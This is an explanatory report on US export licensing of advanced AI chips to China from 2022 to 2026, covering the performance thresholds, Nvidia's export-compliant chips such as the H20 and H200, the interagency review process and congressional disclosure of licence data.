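# Export licensing as a barrier to market access: the US controls on AI chips sold to China

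## What an export licence is, and how requiring one can close a market

An export licence is a government's permission to send a specific item to a specific buyer abroad for a specific use. Most goods leave the United States without one. For certain goods, mainly those with both civilian and military uses, the government requires a licence, and exporting without one is illegal. Since August 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful artificial intelligence chips to China, on the ground that the Chinese military could use them.

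A licence requirement formally obliges a company only to ask permission, but people began calling it a ban almost at once. McGregor (2022), *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, used the word in its headline six days after the first letter went out, and three years later Fortune (2025) still described Nvidia as barred from selling its leading AI processors in China. Whether "ban" is accurate depends on what happens after a company applies, which has changed several times since 2022.

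### The chips and the Chinese market

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers. Developers train it by running huge amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting the numbers a little after each error. Nearly all of that work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processors, chips that Nvidia first sold for drawing images in video games, became the standard tool for AI because they handle thousands of these operations at once, whereas an ordinary computer processor handles a few.

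Developers train leading AI models on thousands of connected chips, sometimes many more, so the speed at which chips exchange data matters as well as the speed of each chip. Answering users' questions with a trained model also takes chips, and the number needed grows with the number of users. A developer with weaker chips can often compensate by using more of them, but this takes more electricity, time and engineering effort. Governments can control chips more easily than software or ideas because chips are physical objects and only a small number of companies design them.

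Nvidia, a Californian company, is the largest of those designers. The oldest of its AI chips discussed here is the A100. Next came the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the stronger H200 and the H20, a weakened version that Nvidia built for China to comply with the American rules. Blackwell followed, and in November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had shipped the next generation, Vera Rubin. By then the H200, the subject of most of the licensing disputes of 2026, was two generations behind. Data-centre chips and equipment brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. AMD, a smaller American rival, sells competing data-centre chips, and the controls have applied to it from the start.

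China has been one of Nvidia's largest foreign markets. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in its annual report, gives the revenue from customers with headquarters in China, including Hong Kong:

| Fiscal year ending | Revenue from China-based customers | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |

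These figures include gaming chips and everything else Nvidia sells, and a customer with its headquarters in China may take delivery in another country. All three years also fall after the controls began, so none of them was a year of open trade. Revenue from China still doubled in one of those years, because a licence requirement closes only the part of a market that it covers, and Nvidia could go on selling chips that fell below the thresholds.

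Chinese demand for the covered chips is harder to measure, but the licence applications offer a rough guide. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), Nvidia and AMD asked for permission to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and officials approved a little over 879,000. Companies may apply for more than they expect to sell, so 3.4 million is probably an upper limit. The approvals include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, three of the country's biggest technology companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

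A second commercial reason to care about China was that programmers write AI software for a particular maker's chips, and moving it to another maker's takes work. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that the controls would push Chinese customers toward Chinese chips and shut American companies out, as Fortune reported. On that view, a company that loses a sale may also lose later ones, since the customer may not come back when the rules change.

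### Who grants licences, and on what terms

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export licensing for civilian goods with military uses. It writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which specify what items need a licence, for which destinations and users. The legal basis for the EAR is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), in which Congress gave the president standing authority to control such exports.

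A licence requirement can depend on the item, the country, the buyer or the purpose, and often on a combination of these. For AI chips, it depends mainly on whether their performance exceeds certain thresholds. The requirement can also cover chips that never enter China. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) describes a rule of 16 November 2026 that will require exporters to obtain licences for advanced chips bound for data centres in other countries if those centres provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule takes effect 90 days after its issue.

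A licence requirement only obliges the exporter to apply. The chance of approval depends on the review policy, which is the published stance officials take towards applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant overcomes a strong default against the sale. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts, with no default answer. The difference can be worth billions of dollars, even though the exporter fills in the same forms. Applications to sell the H200 to Chinese companies faced a presumption of denial until January 2026, when the government kept the licence requirement but moved to case-by-case review, subject to security conditions (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

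### An embargo and a licence requirement compared

An embargo is a government order to stop all trade with a country, or trade in particular goods. Like a licence requirement, it can leave sellers with no orders, but it works differently.

The most basic difference between an embargo and a licence requirement is who has to act. Under an embargo, the government acts once and the exporter only has to stop selling. Under a licence requirement, the exporter must find a buyer willing to wait, describe the intended use and file an application, then repeat the process for the next buyer. If the exporter decides this is hopeless and never applies, the sale is lost without an official refusal. Counts of refusals therefore understate how much trade a licence requirement prevents.

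An embargo also has to be public, since everyone must obey it, but a licence requirement can be imposed privately. BIS usually creates one by publishing a rule, but it can also bind a single company immediately by sending it a letter, known to exporters as an "is informed" letter. The controls on AI chips began this way. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022) reproduces Nvidia's account that on 26 August 2022 the government informed it that it needed a licence, effective immediately, for any future export of the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. The public learned of the letter because Nvidia is publicly traded and reported it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, whereas a privately owned company might not have disclosed it.

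Decisions on applications are even less visible, because licence applications are generally confidential under ECRA. The totals for chip sales to China became public in November 2026 only because the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his powers under the act to release them. The committee called this the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history.

A licence requirement is also easier to reverse than an embargo. A government must withdraw its order to end an embargo, and the US president cannot do this alone if Congress has written the embargo into law, as it has with Cuba. Officials can loosen a licence requirement by granting licences, and tighten it again by no longer granting them. But a quick reversal may restore few of the lost sales, as happened with Nvidia's H20 chip. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip in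 China, and in August it granted some licences. By then, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report of February 2026, the company had taken a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. It went on to earn about $60 million under the new licences, compared with $4.6 billion from sales of Hopper chips to China in the single quarter in which the April notice arrived.

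Finally, a government can present a licence requirement differently from an embargo. A government that declares an embargo has to defend closing a market, both to the other country and to its own exporters. With a licence requirement, it can say that it has prohibited nothing and will consider every proper application, while assuring domestic critics that no sensitive chip leaves without official consent. This argument is more useful in diplomacy than in trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods, lists export licences among the forms a forbidden trade restriction can take, and a government that relies on them may still have to invoke the treaty's national security exception.

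In American practice, licensing and embargoes overlap more than this comparison suggests. The EAR implement much of the embargo on Cuba by requiring a licence for nearly all goods, with a general policy of refusing applications. An embargo seems better understood as one end of a scale, where almost everything needs a licence and applicants know in advance to expect a refusal. The controls on AI chips have moved closer to an embargo at some times and further from one at others.

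### When permission works like a prohibition

A licence requirement can have the effect of a ban, usually called a de facto ban. Sales remain legally possible but do not happen, because officials refuse or delay licences, or because getting one is too uncertain to plan on.

A licence requirement can close a market most obviously when the government refuses the licence. Delay can also close it, since a buyer who needs computing power this year may not wait for a chip that is becoming less competitive. Uncertainty hurts a seller even before it applies, because it may have to commit to production without knowing whether it will get a licence. Nvidia reports that some of its products have taken more than twelve months to manufacture, and that it sometimes places orders for components that it cannot cancel. A government can also grant a licence on terms that make the sale unattractive. The H200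 licences of 2026 require the chips to be inspected in the United States before they go on to China, which exposes them to a 25% American import tariff.

Nvidia recognised most of these risks from the beginning. In the filing that WorldECR quotes, it warned that it could apply for a licence on a customer's behalf but had "no assurance" of getting one, or even a prompt answer. It estimated that about $400 million of that quarter's expected sales was at risk. Within days, the government gave it time-limited permission to keep supporting American users of the A100 and to continue developing the H100 using its operations in China and Hong Kong. BNN Bloomberg (2022) noted that the announcement mentioned no licence for Chinese customers. The requirement's wording had not changed, but Nvidia could now continue this work while sales to Chinese customers remained blocked.

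To call a licence requirement a de facto ban, one needs evidence that licensing caused the lack of sales, because the buyer's government can also block imports and a company can stop selling for its own reasons. By the spring of 2026 Nvidia held licences to sell H200s to particular Chinese customers, but it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. It later sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Reuters. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason.

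### Main events, 2022 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | US government letters require Nvidia and AMD to obtain licences for their top AI chips bound for China and Russia |
| October 2022 | BIS publishes its first general rule on advanced AI chips for China |
| October 2023 | BIS revises the thresholds and brings more chips under the requirement |
| January 2025 | BIS issues a worldwide licensing framework for AI chips |
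| April 2025 | The government informs Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence for China |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces the withdrawal of the worldwide framework |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to pay the government 15% of revenue from licensed chip sales to China |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200 |
| January 2026 | BIS moves H200 applications to case-by-case review |
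| 16 November 2026 | The Commerce Department extends the licence requirement to chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China |
| 19 November 2026 | The House Foreign Affairs Committee releases licence records for Nvidia and AMD chips |

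## Which chips need a licence, and how the thresholds work

Whether a chip needs an export licence depends on its classification, its destination, its buyer and where the buyer is headquartered. Exporters first check the classification in the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive goods in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives every entry a code. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first general rule on AI chips, created the code 3A090 for chips above certain performance thresholds and 4A090 for computers and components that contain them. A company therefore cannot avoid the requirement by selling a finished server instead of a bare chip. It also cannot avoid it by spreading the computing power over several small chips on one circuit board, because the thresholds apply to the board as a whole, according to a 2023 analysis by CSET, a research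 centre at Georgetown University.

Some powerful chips already had other codes, for instance because they encrypt data. The 2022 rule covered them with a general phrase, and exporters complained that they could not tell which products were covered. A year later BIS replaced the phrase with a specific paragraph in each of nine other codes.

### Destination and buyer

At first the licence requirement for 3A090 chips applied to exports to China. In October 2023, after reports that Chinese buyers were obtaining chips through third countries, BIS extended it to 43 more countries, by CSET's count, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. Applications to export to countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, faced the same presumption of denial as those for China. For the other countries BIS adopted a presumption of approval, so the licence served mainly to let officials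 see where chips were going. A January 2025 framework extended the requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world, but four months later the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the framework.

The 2023 rule also introduced a licence requirement for sales anywhere in the world to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another embargoed country. BIS added it because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, and CSET describes it as the first time BIS had based a requirement on the buyer's headquarters. In CSET's example, officials would probably refuse a licence to ship H100s to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, but grant one if the buyer there were a subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud.

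Since the relaxation of January 2026, an application to send an H200 to a Chinese company in China can receive case-by-case review, but an application to send the same chip to that company's data centre in Germany still faces a presumption of denial.

Exports to some buyers need a licence for much more than advanced chips. The Entity List names companies, universities and other bodies that officials have reasonable cause to believe are involved, or may become involved, in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy. For many of them, the requirement covers every item subject to the EAR, including goods that other Chinese customers can buy without a licence. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It adds names by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove them.

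In October 2022 BIS tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, including several supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek. The 28 also included the National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors in supercomputers that officials believed were supporting nuclear weapons work.

### How American law reaches chips made in Taiwan

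Export controls would cover few AI chips if they applied only to goods leaving the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan, and a finished chip could go from there to China without entering the United States.

BIS closes this gap with the foreign direct product rule, which makes certain foreign-made goods subject to the EAR. The rule covers an AI chip if two conditions are met. First, the chip must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. Advanced chipmaking depends heavily on American machines and design software, so this condition is easy to meet. Second, the company shipping the chip must know that it is going to China or into equipment bound for China. If both conditions are met,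 a company of any nationality needs an American licence to send a 3A090 chip from Taiwan to China.

BIS wrote three versions of this rule in October 2022. One covers chips above the 3A090 thresholds, another covers goods for supercomputers in China, and the third covers goods for the 28 listed bodies. The second and third can also apply to chips below those thresholds.

The same rule restricts China's own chip designers. A Chinese company that uses American software to design a chip above the thresholds needs a licence to send the design files to TSMC. This is hard to enforce. According to CSET, foundries (companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs) cannot screen incoming files for performance and rely largely on what the customer tells them. In 2023 BIS told foundries to investigate any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory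 used in AI chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shifted the burden of proof by requiring a foundry to presume that an advanced processor falls under 3A090. The foundry can overcome this presumption with an attestation from an approved or authorised designer, or with proof from itself or an approved packaging company that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

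### Measuring a chip

The thresholds rest on two calculations:

Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic silicon in square millimetres

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts each step as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied.

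Multiplying by the bit length puts low-precision and high-precision arithmetic on a common scale. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 4,992. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the exporter must use the highest. The exporter must also use the maker's peak claimed speed, but not the higher speeds quoted for tables with many zeros.

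To calculate density, the exporter counts the whole area of each modern logic die (the piece of silicon that does the processing), including its built-in memory but not separate memory stacks. The table applies the formulas to the published specifications of the large-server versions of each chip.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second × bits | TPP | Density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
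|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 × 8 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 624 × 8 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 × 8 | 20,920 | – | 896 | 6,000 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 14,000 × 4 | 56,000 | – | 1,800 | 8,000 |

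The A100 and A800 use a die of 826 square millimetres, and the four Hopper chips from the H100 to the H200 use one of 814. The last two chips have no density figure because their TPP is so high that density doesn't affect whether they need a licence.

### The 2022 test and the chips that passed it

The letter Nvidia received in August 2022 covered the A100, the H100 and any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips, as ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reported. In October, BIS turned this comparison into numerical thresholds that applied to every company. A chip came under 3A090 if it had a TPP of 4,800 or more (the term TPP came later, but the calculation was essentially the same) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 exceeds the first threshold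 by 4% and meets the second exactly, so BIS seems to have set the thresholds to capture it.

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia had to change only one. It produced the A800 and H800, which kept the full speed of the A100 and H100 on the calculations that matter most for AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes them as basically identical to the originals apart from slower connections and, in the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI developers rarely do.

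The slower link put customers at a disadvantage, because chips that train a model together exchange data constantly and may sit idle while they wait for it. But the interconnect limit was a weak barrier to skilled developers, who can reduce this traffic or schedule it alongside other work. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s, using techniques that made up for the limited bandwidth.

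The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reached much the same view within a year. It explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that additional chips could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It dropped the interconnect condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. The A800 and H800 had the same TPP as the chips they replaced, so both now needed one.

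### The 2023 bands and the H20

Even after BIS removed the interconnect condition, a buyer could get round the rule by combining more chips that each fell below 4,800. BIS could have lowered the threshold to 1,600, but CSET points out that this would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips, which the government did not want to control. Performance density separates old chips from new ones, because newer designs and manufacturing methods fit more computing power into the same area.

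Consider a chip with half the A100's computing power on half its area. Its TPP would be 2,496, far below the 2022 threshold, but its density would still be 6.0. Two of them would match an A100. Under the 2023 rule this chip needs a licence, because it falls in the upper of two bands:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of a data-centre chip bound for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence required (3A090.a) |
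| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence required (3A090.a) |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notification first (3A090.b) |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notification first (3A090.b) |

The lower band covers chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes as just below the restricted threshold. The exporter notifies the Bureau before shipping, and officials have 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead or needs a licence. This gives officials warning of products designed to fall slightly short of the threshold.

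Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Chips above that figure go through the notification procedure, which applied to Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip.

The H20 fell below both bands. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below 2,400, the level at which even a density of 1.6 would have required notification. Below 2,400 the density limit rises to 3.2, and the H20 has a density of 2.9. Nvidia stayed under these limits by disabling most of the arithmetic capacity of a full-size Hopper die. The large die kept the density down because the rule counts its whole area, including the disabled parts. On a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same performance would have reached the density limit.

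To bring the H20 under the licensing thresholds, Nvidia gave up about 85% of the H100's TPP. But it could restore the connection speed to 900 gigabytes per second, because BIS no longer measured it. The H20 was therefore much slower than the H800 at calculation but more than twice as fast at exchanging data with other chips.

### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures how quickly a chip can calculate, but not how quickly it can fetch data. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the thresholds leave out the size and bandwidth of a chip's memory, although both are particularly important for AI.

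The omission of memory bandwidth matters most when a model is answering users. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory. If a model has 70 billion numbers of one byte each, the chip has to read about 70 gigabytes to produce one piece of text for one user. An H100, with memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second, can do this at most 48 times a second. An H20 can do it at most 57 times a second, although its TPP is only 15% of the H100's.

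This calculation makes the H20 look somewhat better than it is. Calculating speed matters more when a chip serves many users together, because the chip can read the numbers once and use them for everyone, and it matters much more in training. But Chinese companies needed chips to run models as well as to train them, and for part of that work the H20 was better than a chip the United States had banned from sale without a licence.

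In 2024 BIS began to control high-bandwidth memory sold separately, under a new paragraph, 3A090.c. The memory needs a licence if its bandwidth divided by the area of its package exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Del Sozzo and colleagues judge that this generally restricts everything newer than HBM2, an eight-year-old standard. The control made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips, but it did not cover the H20, because the paragraph excludes memory already packaged with a processor.

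The H20 came under a licence requirement only in April 2025, through a letter that Nvidia then made public, as Fortune reported. The letter also covered chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect speed, neither of which the 2023 thresholds measured.

### The January 2026 lines

Unlike the earlier thresholds, those of January 2026 determine which of the chips that need a licence can receive case-by-case review for sale to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also meet conditions on supply, security and testing.

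BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 is about a quarter below the limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,920, only 0.4% below the limit, and its memory bandwidth is 8% below. AMD was already selling the MI325X, so BIS appears to have set the TPP limit to accommodate it.

The B300 far exceeds both limits. Blackwell chips consist of two joined dies, but selling one die separately would not get under the limits, because half a B300 would still have a TPP of about 28,000.

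The memory limit only partly resolves the earlier objection. It covers all the memory a processor uses, inside or outside its package, so a company cannot meet the limit by moving some of the memory outside. But it applies only to chips that already need a licence. The rule did not change the 3A090 thresholds, which still do not include memory bandwidth. A new chip with low TPP and very fast memory could therefore fall outside the published thresholds, as the H20 did, and BIS would have to use another letter to stop it.

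### Building to a line that moves

Nvidia broke no rule by designing chips to fall below the thresholds, and any company with customers in China has good reason to offer them the best chip allowed. To stay below the 2022 thresholds, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800. For the 2023 thresholds, it designed the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2. BIS nevertheless treated some of these chips as workarounds, and each time the government later required a licence for the leading product.

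These changes can come faster than a company can adapt. BIS has defended short notice by arguing that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and components. But a company that designs a chip to meet the current threshold may have to sell it under a new one, as happened to Nvidia with the H20.

The January 2026 rule may discourage such designs. According to BIS's summary, the rule limits case-by-case review to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it came out. If officials apply this strictly, a company cannot qualify for the easier review by designing a new chip with a TPP of 20,999.

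The level of the threshold makes a large difference to the chips Chinese buyers can get. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the B300, the most powerful Nvidia chip in their data, with the best one Nvidia could export under successive rules. The B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of the H800, the best chip allowed under the 2022 test, and 23.6 times that of the H20, the best allowed under the tighter rules that followed. Permission to sell the H200 brought the ratio back to 3.54, because the H200 has the same TPP as the H800. The B300 also offered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, but only 2.57 times as much as the H200. These comparisons use theoretical peak performance and assume that buyers cannot get stronger chips by other routes.

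A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.43 years. If that continues, a chip at the limit that matches the best available today will be half as powerful as the best in about 17 months, and a quarter as powerful in under three years. BIS would have to raise the limits regularly to keep the gap constant.

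## How a licence application is decided, and who can challenge the decision

A company that wants to sell a covered chip to a Chinese customer first files an application with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The application identifies the chip and its classification, the quantity and price, the buyer, any intermediary, the final user and the intended use. The company also attaches supporting documents and, if the case needs explaining, a letter. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) on processing applications, a licence covers only the items, uses and parties that the exporter described. A false or misleading statement makes the licence void from the day of issue.

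### Review by four departments

Once BIS registers an application in its electronic system, it has nine days to check the classification, ask for anything missing, and either decide the application or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy have the right to review any application, though each can tell BIS that it does not need to see certain types. BIS controls AI chips mainly on grounds of regional stability, which concerns both Defense and State. Energy's main interest is preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

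BIS considers the chip and its intended use, the reliability of every party to the sale, and any intelligence about them. The other departments have 30 days from the referral to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and the regulation that support them. If a department does not reply in time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

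These rules date from President Clinton's *Executive Order 12981* (1995). As written, they favour the exporter, because an agency that does not respond is treated as consenting and only a recommendation to refuse needs a legal justification. But a review policy that presumes denial can cancel much of that advantage, because a reviewer who wants to refuse already has a regulation to cite.

### How disagreements reach the President

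If the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, made up of officials from the same four departments. The exporter can present information to the committee in person at an open session. The Commerce Secretary appoints the committee's chair, who considers the departments' recommendations and decides the application without a vote.

A department that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials at assistant secretary level decide by majority vote. The next appeal is to the Export Administration Review Board, where the heads of the four departments also decide by majority vote. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA take part at each level but have no vote. A department head who loses at the Board can appeal to the President.

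| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial processing | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State and Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee decision | The chair | 14 | 53 |
| First appeal | Any department that disagrees | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee decision | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Second appeal | Any department that disagrees | 5 | 74 |
| Review Board decision | Majority vote | 11 | 85 |
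| Appeal to the President | Any department that disagrees | 5 | 90 |

The deadlines add up to 90 days, the order's limit for settling an application or referring it to the President. The order sets no deadline for the President.

The first appeal must come from an official whose appointment the Senate has confirmed, or someone acting in such a post, and later appeals must come from the head of the department. Few department heads are likely to get involved over an ordinary shipment, so the chair of the Operating Committee probably makes the final decision in most disputes. This gives Commerce, the department closest to American business, more influence than its single vote on the higher bodies would suggest.

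The procedure is designed for disputes that start with officials and move upwards. But President Trump made the decision on the H200 himself, announcing it in December 2025, and BIS relaxed its review policy a month later. The departments could still examine each buyer and each set of conditions, but they no longer decided whether the chip should go to China at all.

### How the clock stops

An application can take much longer than 90 days without anyone missing a deadline, because many kinds of delay do not count towards the limit. These include the time an exporter takes to answer a department's request for information and any delay the exporter agrees to. An exporter that still hopes for a licence has little reason to refuse a delay.

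The clock on processing an application also stops for a pre-licence check, in which the US government confirms who the recipient is and whether it is reliable. Officials must request the check within five days of deciding they need one and analyse the result within five days, but the check itself has no time limit. If the customer or its government prevents the check, officials take that into account when they decide the application, so the Chinese government can damage a Chinese company's chances by keeping American inspectors out.

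Officials may also ask a foreign government for assurances about how the customer will use the goods, which pauses the time limit for deciding the application until that government replies.

Suppose a department asks for more information, the exporter needs 40 days to get it from its Chinese customer, and a pre-licence check then takes another 60 days. Neither period counts on the official clock. If the chair of the Operating Committee decides on day 53 of that clock, the exporter has waited 153 days even though no official has missed a deadline.

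Even when officials miss a deadline, the legal effect is small. Neither the order nor the regulation grants the licence automatically after 90 days, and the order gives exporters no right they could enforce against the government. ECRA requires licensing decisions to be "expeditious", according to the U.S. Code's *§ 4815. Licensing*, and requires officials to tell applicants the status of their application and the reason for any denial. But Congress endorsed the 1995 procedure only as a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no binding force, according to the U.S. Code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's web page *Operating Committee (OC)* describes the committee chair's 14 days as an average, although the regulation sets them as a limit.

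### The four outcomes

BIS can approve an application as it stands or with conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips. The exporter must inform the other parties of any conditions that apply to them. BIS can revoke any licence, in whole or in part, without notice.

A denial takes longer because BIS first sends the exporter an intent-to-deny letter, which gives the legal basis and any changes that would make BIS reconsider. It also explains the specific reasons, but only as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The exporter has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS says it has changed its mind, the denial becomes final 45 days after the date of the letter, and the exporter then has another 45 days to appeal.

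The fourth outcome is "returned without action". BIS returns an application when a deficiency it cannot correct prevents it from processing the case. The exporter can fix the problem and resubmit, but BIS treats the resubmission as a new application and restarts the review period. In the meantime, the exporter has no licence and no denial to appeal.

### What approval rates leave out

The figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 imply that officials approved about 26% of the AI chips Nvidia and AMD asked to sell to China. Officials did not necessarily refuse the other 74%, since some of those requests may have been pending, returned or reduced in size. The share of applications approved could also be very different from the share of chips, because a request for 500 chips would count as much as one for 50,000.

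Approval rates mainly leave out the sales for which nobody applies. Suppose American companies want to make 100 sales. Under a presumption of denial, they file only the 20 applications most likely to succeed, and officials approve 16. The approval rate is 80%, but the companies have lost 84 sales. If officials instead review applications case by case, and the companies file 80 and win 48, the approval rate falls to 60% but the number of sales triples. A high approval rate may therefore mean that officials are generous, or that exporters have stopped applying when they expect a denial.

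Returned applications are just as hard to interpret. Some returns are effectively refusals, while others mean only that the exporter needed no licence. A company that resubmits after a return is counted twice in the totals.

Average processing times can mislead too, because they can include only the applications that officials have decided. When a backlog builds up, as it did in 2025, the oldest cases stay out of the average until officials decide them. A count of decisions doesn't show how many sales companies had considered or how long each buyer had waited since its first request, and both are needed to judge how far licensing restricts trade.

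### Why outsiders can check little

Licence records are confidential, and BIS can release them only if the Commerce Secretary decides that doing so is in the national interest. A company knows what happened to its own applications but usually cannot find out whether officials treated a competitor better. Researchers and journalists depend on official totals, company filings and leaks.

An exporter that is refused a licence has little recourse in the courts. Companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn arbitrary or poorly reasoned decisions, but decisions made under ECRA are exempt from that review. An exporter may still be able to argue that officials violated the Constitution or went entirely beyond their legal powers, but such claims are difficult to win. For an ordinary refusal, the exporter's remedy is an appeal within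 the Commerce Department, which refused the licence in the first place.

Defenders of secrecy have legitimate concerns about exposing the trade secrets in applications and the intelligence used in decisions. A competitor could learn from an application who is buying, how much and at what price. If BIS published its full reasons for refusing a buyer, the buyer might learn how American agencies had found out about its activities.

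But these concerns only justify withholding particular details. BIS could publish quarterly totals by type of chip and outcome without disclosing prices or intelligence. However, because Nvidia and AMD are the main sellers of AI chips, each could work out the other's volumes by subtracting its own from the total. Publishing the figures a year or two late would reduce that problem, since old volumes are less useful to a competitor.

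The buyer's name can sometimes be made public. When the US government notifies Congress of a large government-to-government arms sale, it publishes the customer, the equipment and the estimated cost, even though weapons are at least as sensitive as chips. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for intelligence reports and contract terms than for who received a licence and for how many chips.

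### What Congress can see

Despite this confidentiality, ECRA requires the Commerce Department to give Congress licensing information when the chair or the ranking minority member (the most senior member from the minority party) of the appropriate committee asks for it. This is an unusually strong right for the minority party, which can seldom force an agency to produce documents.

Soon after Trump's announcement on the H200, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats, invoked their statutory right to information about licensing. According to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025), they wrote to the head of BIS on 22 December 2025. They asked for information on the decision by 12 January 2026 and for a briefing before BIS approved any H200 licence. The law did not oblige BIS to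 hold back licences until they had received the information.

The committee can also publish the records, but its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, did so only in November 2026, two days after Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips. Congress can use this power to expose a licensing decision, and perhaps embarrass the officials who made it, but not to prevent it.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

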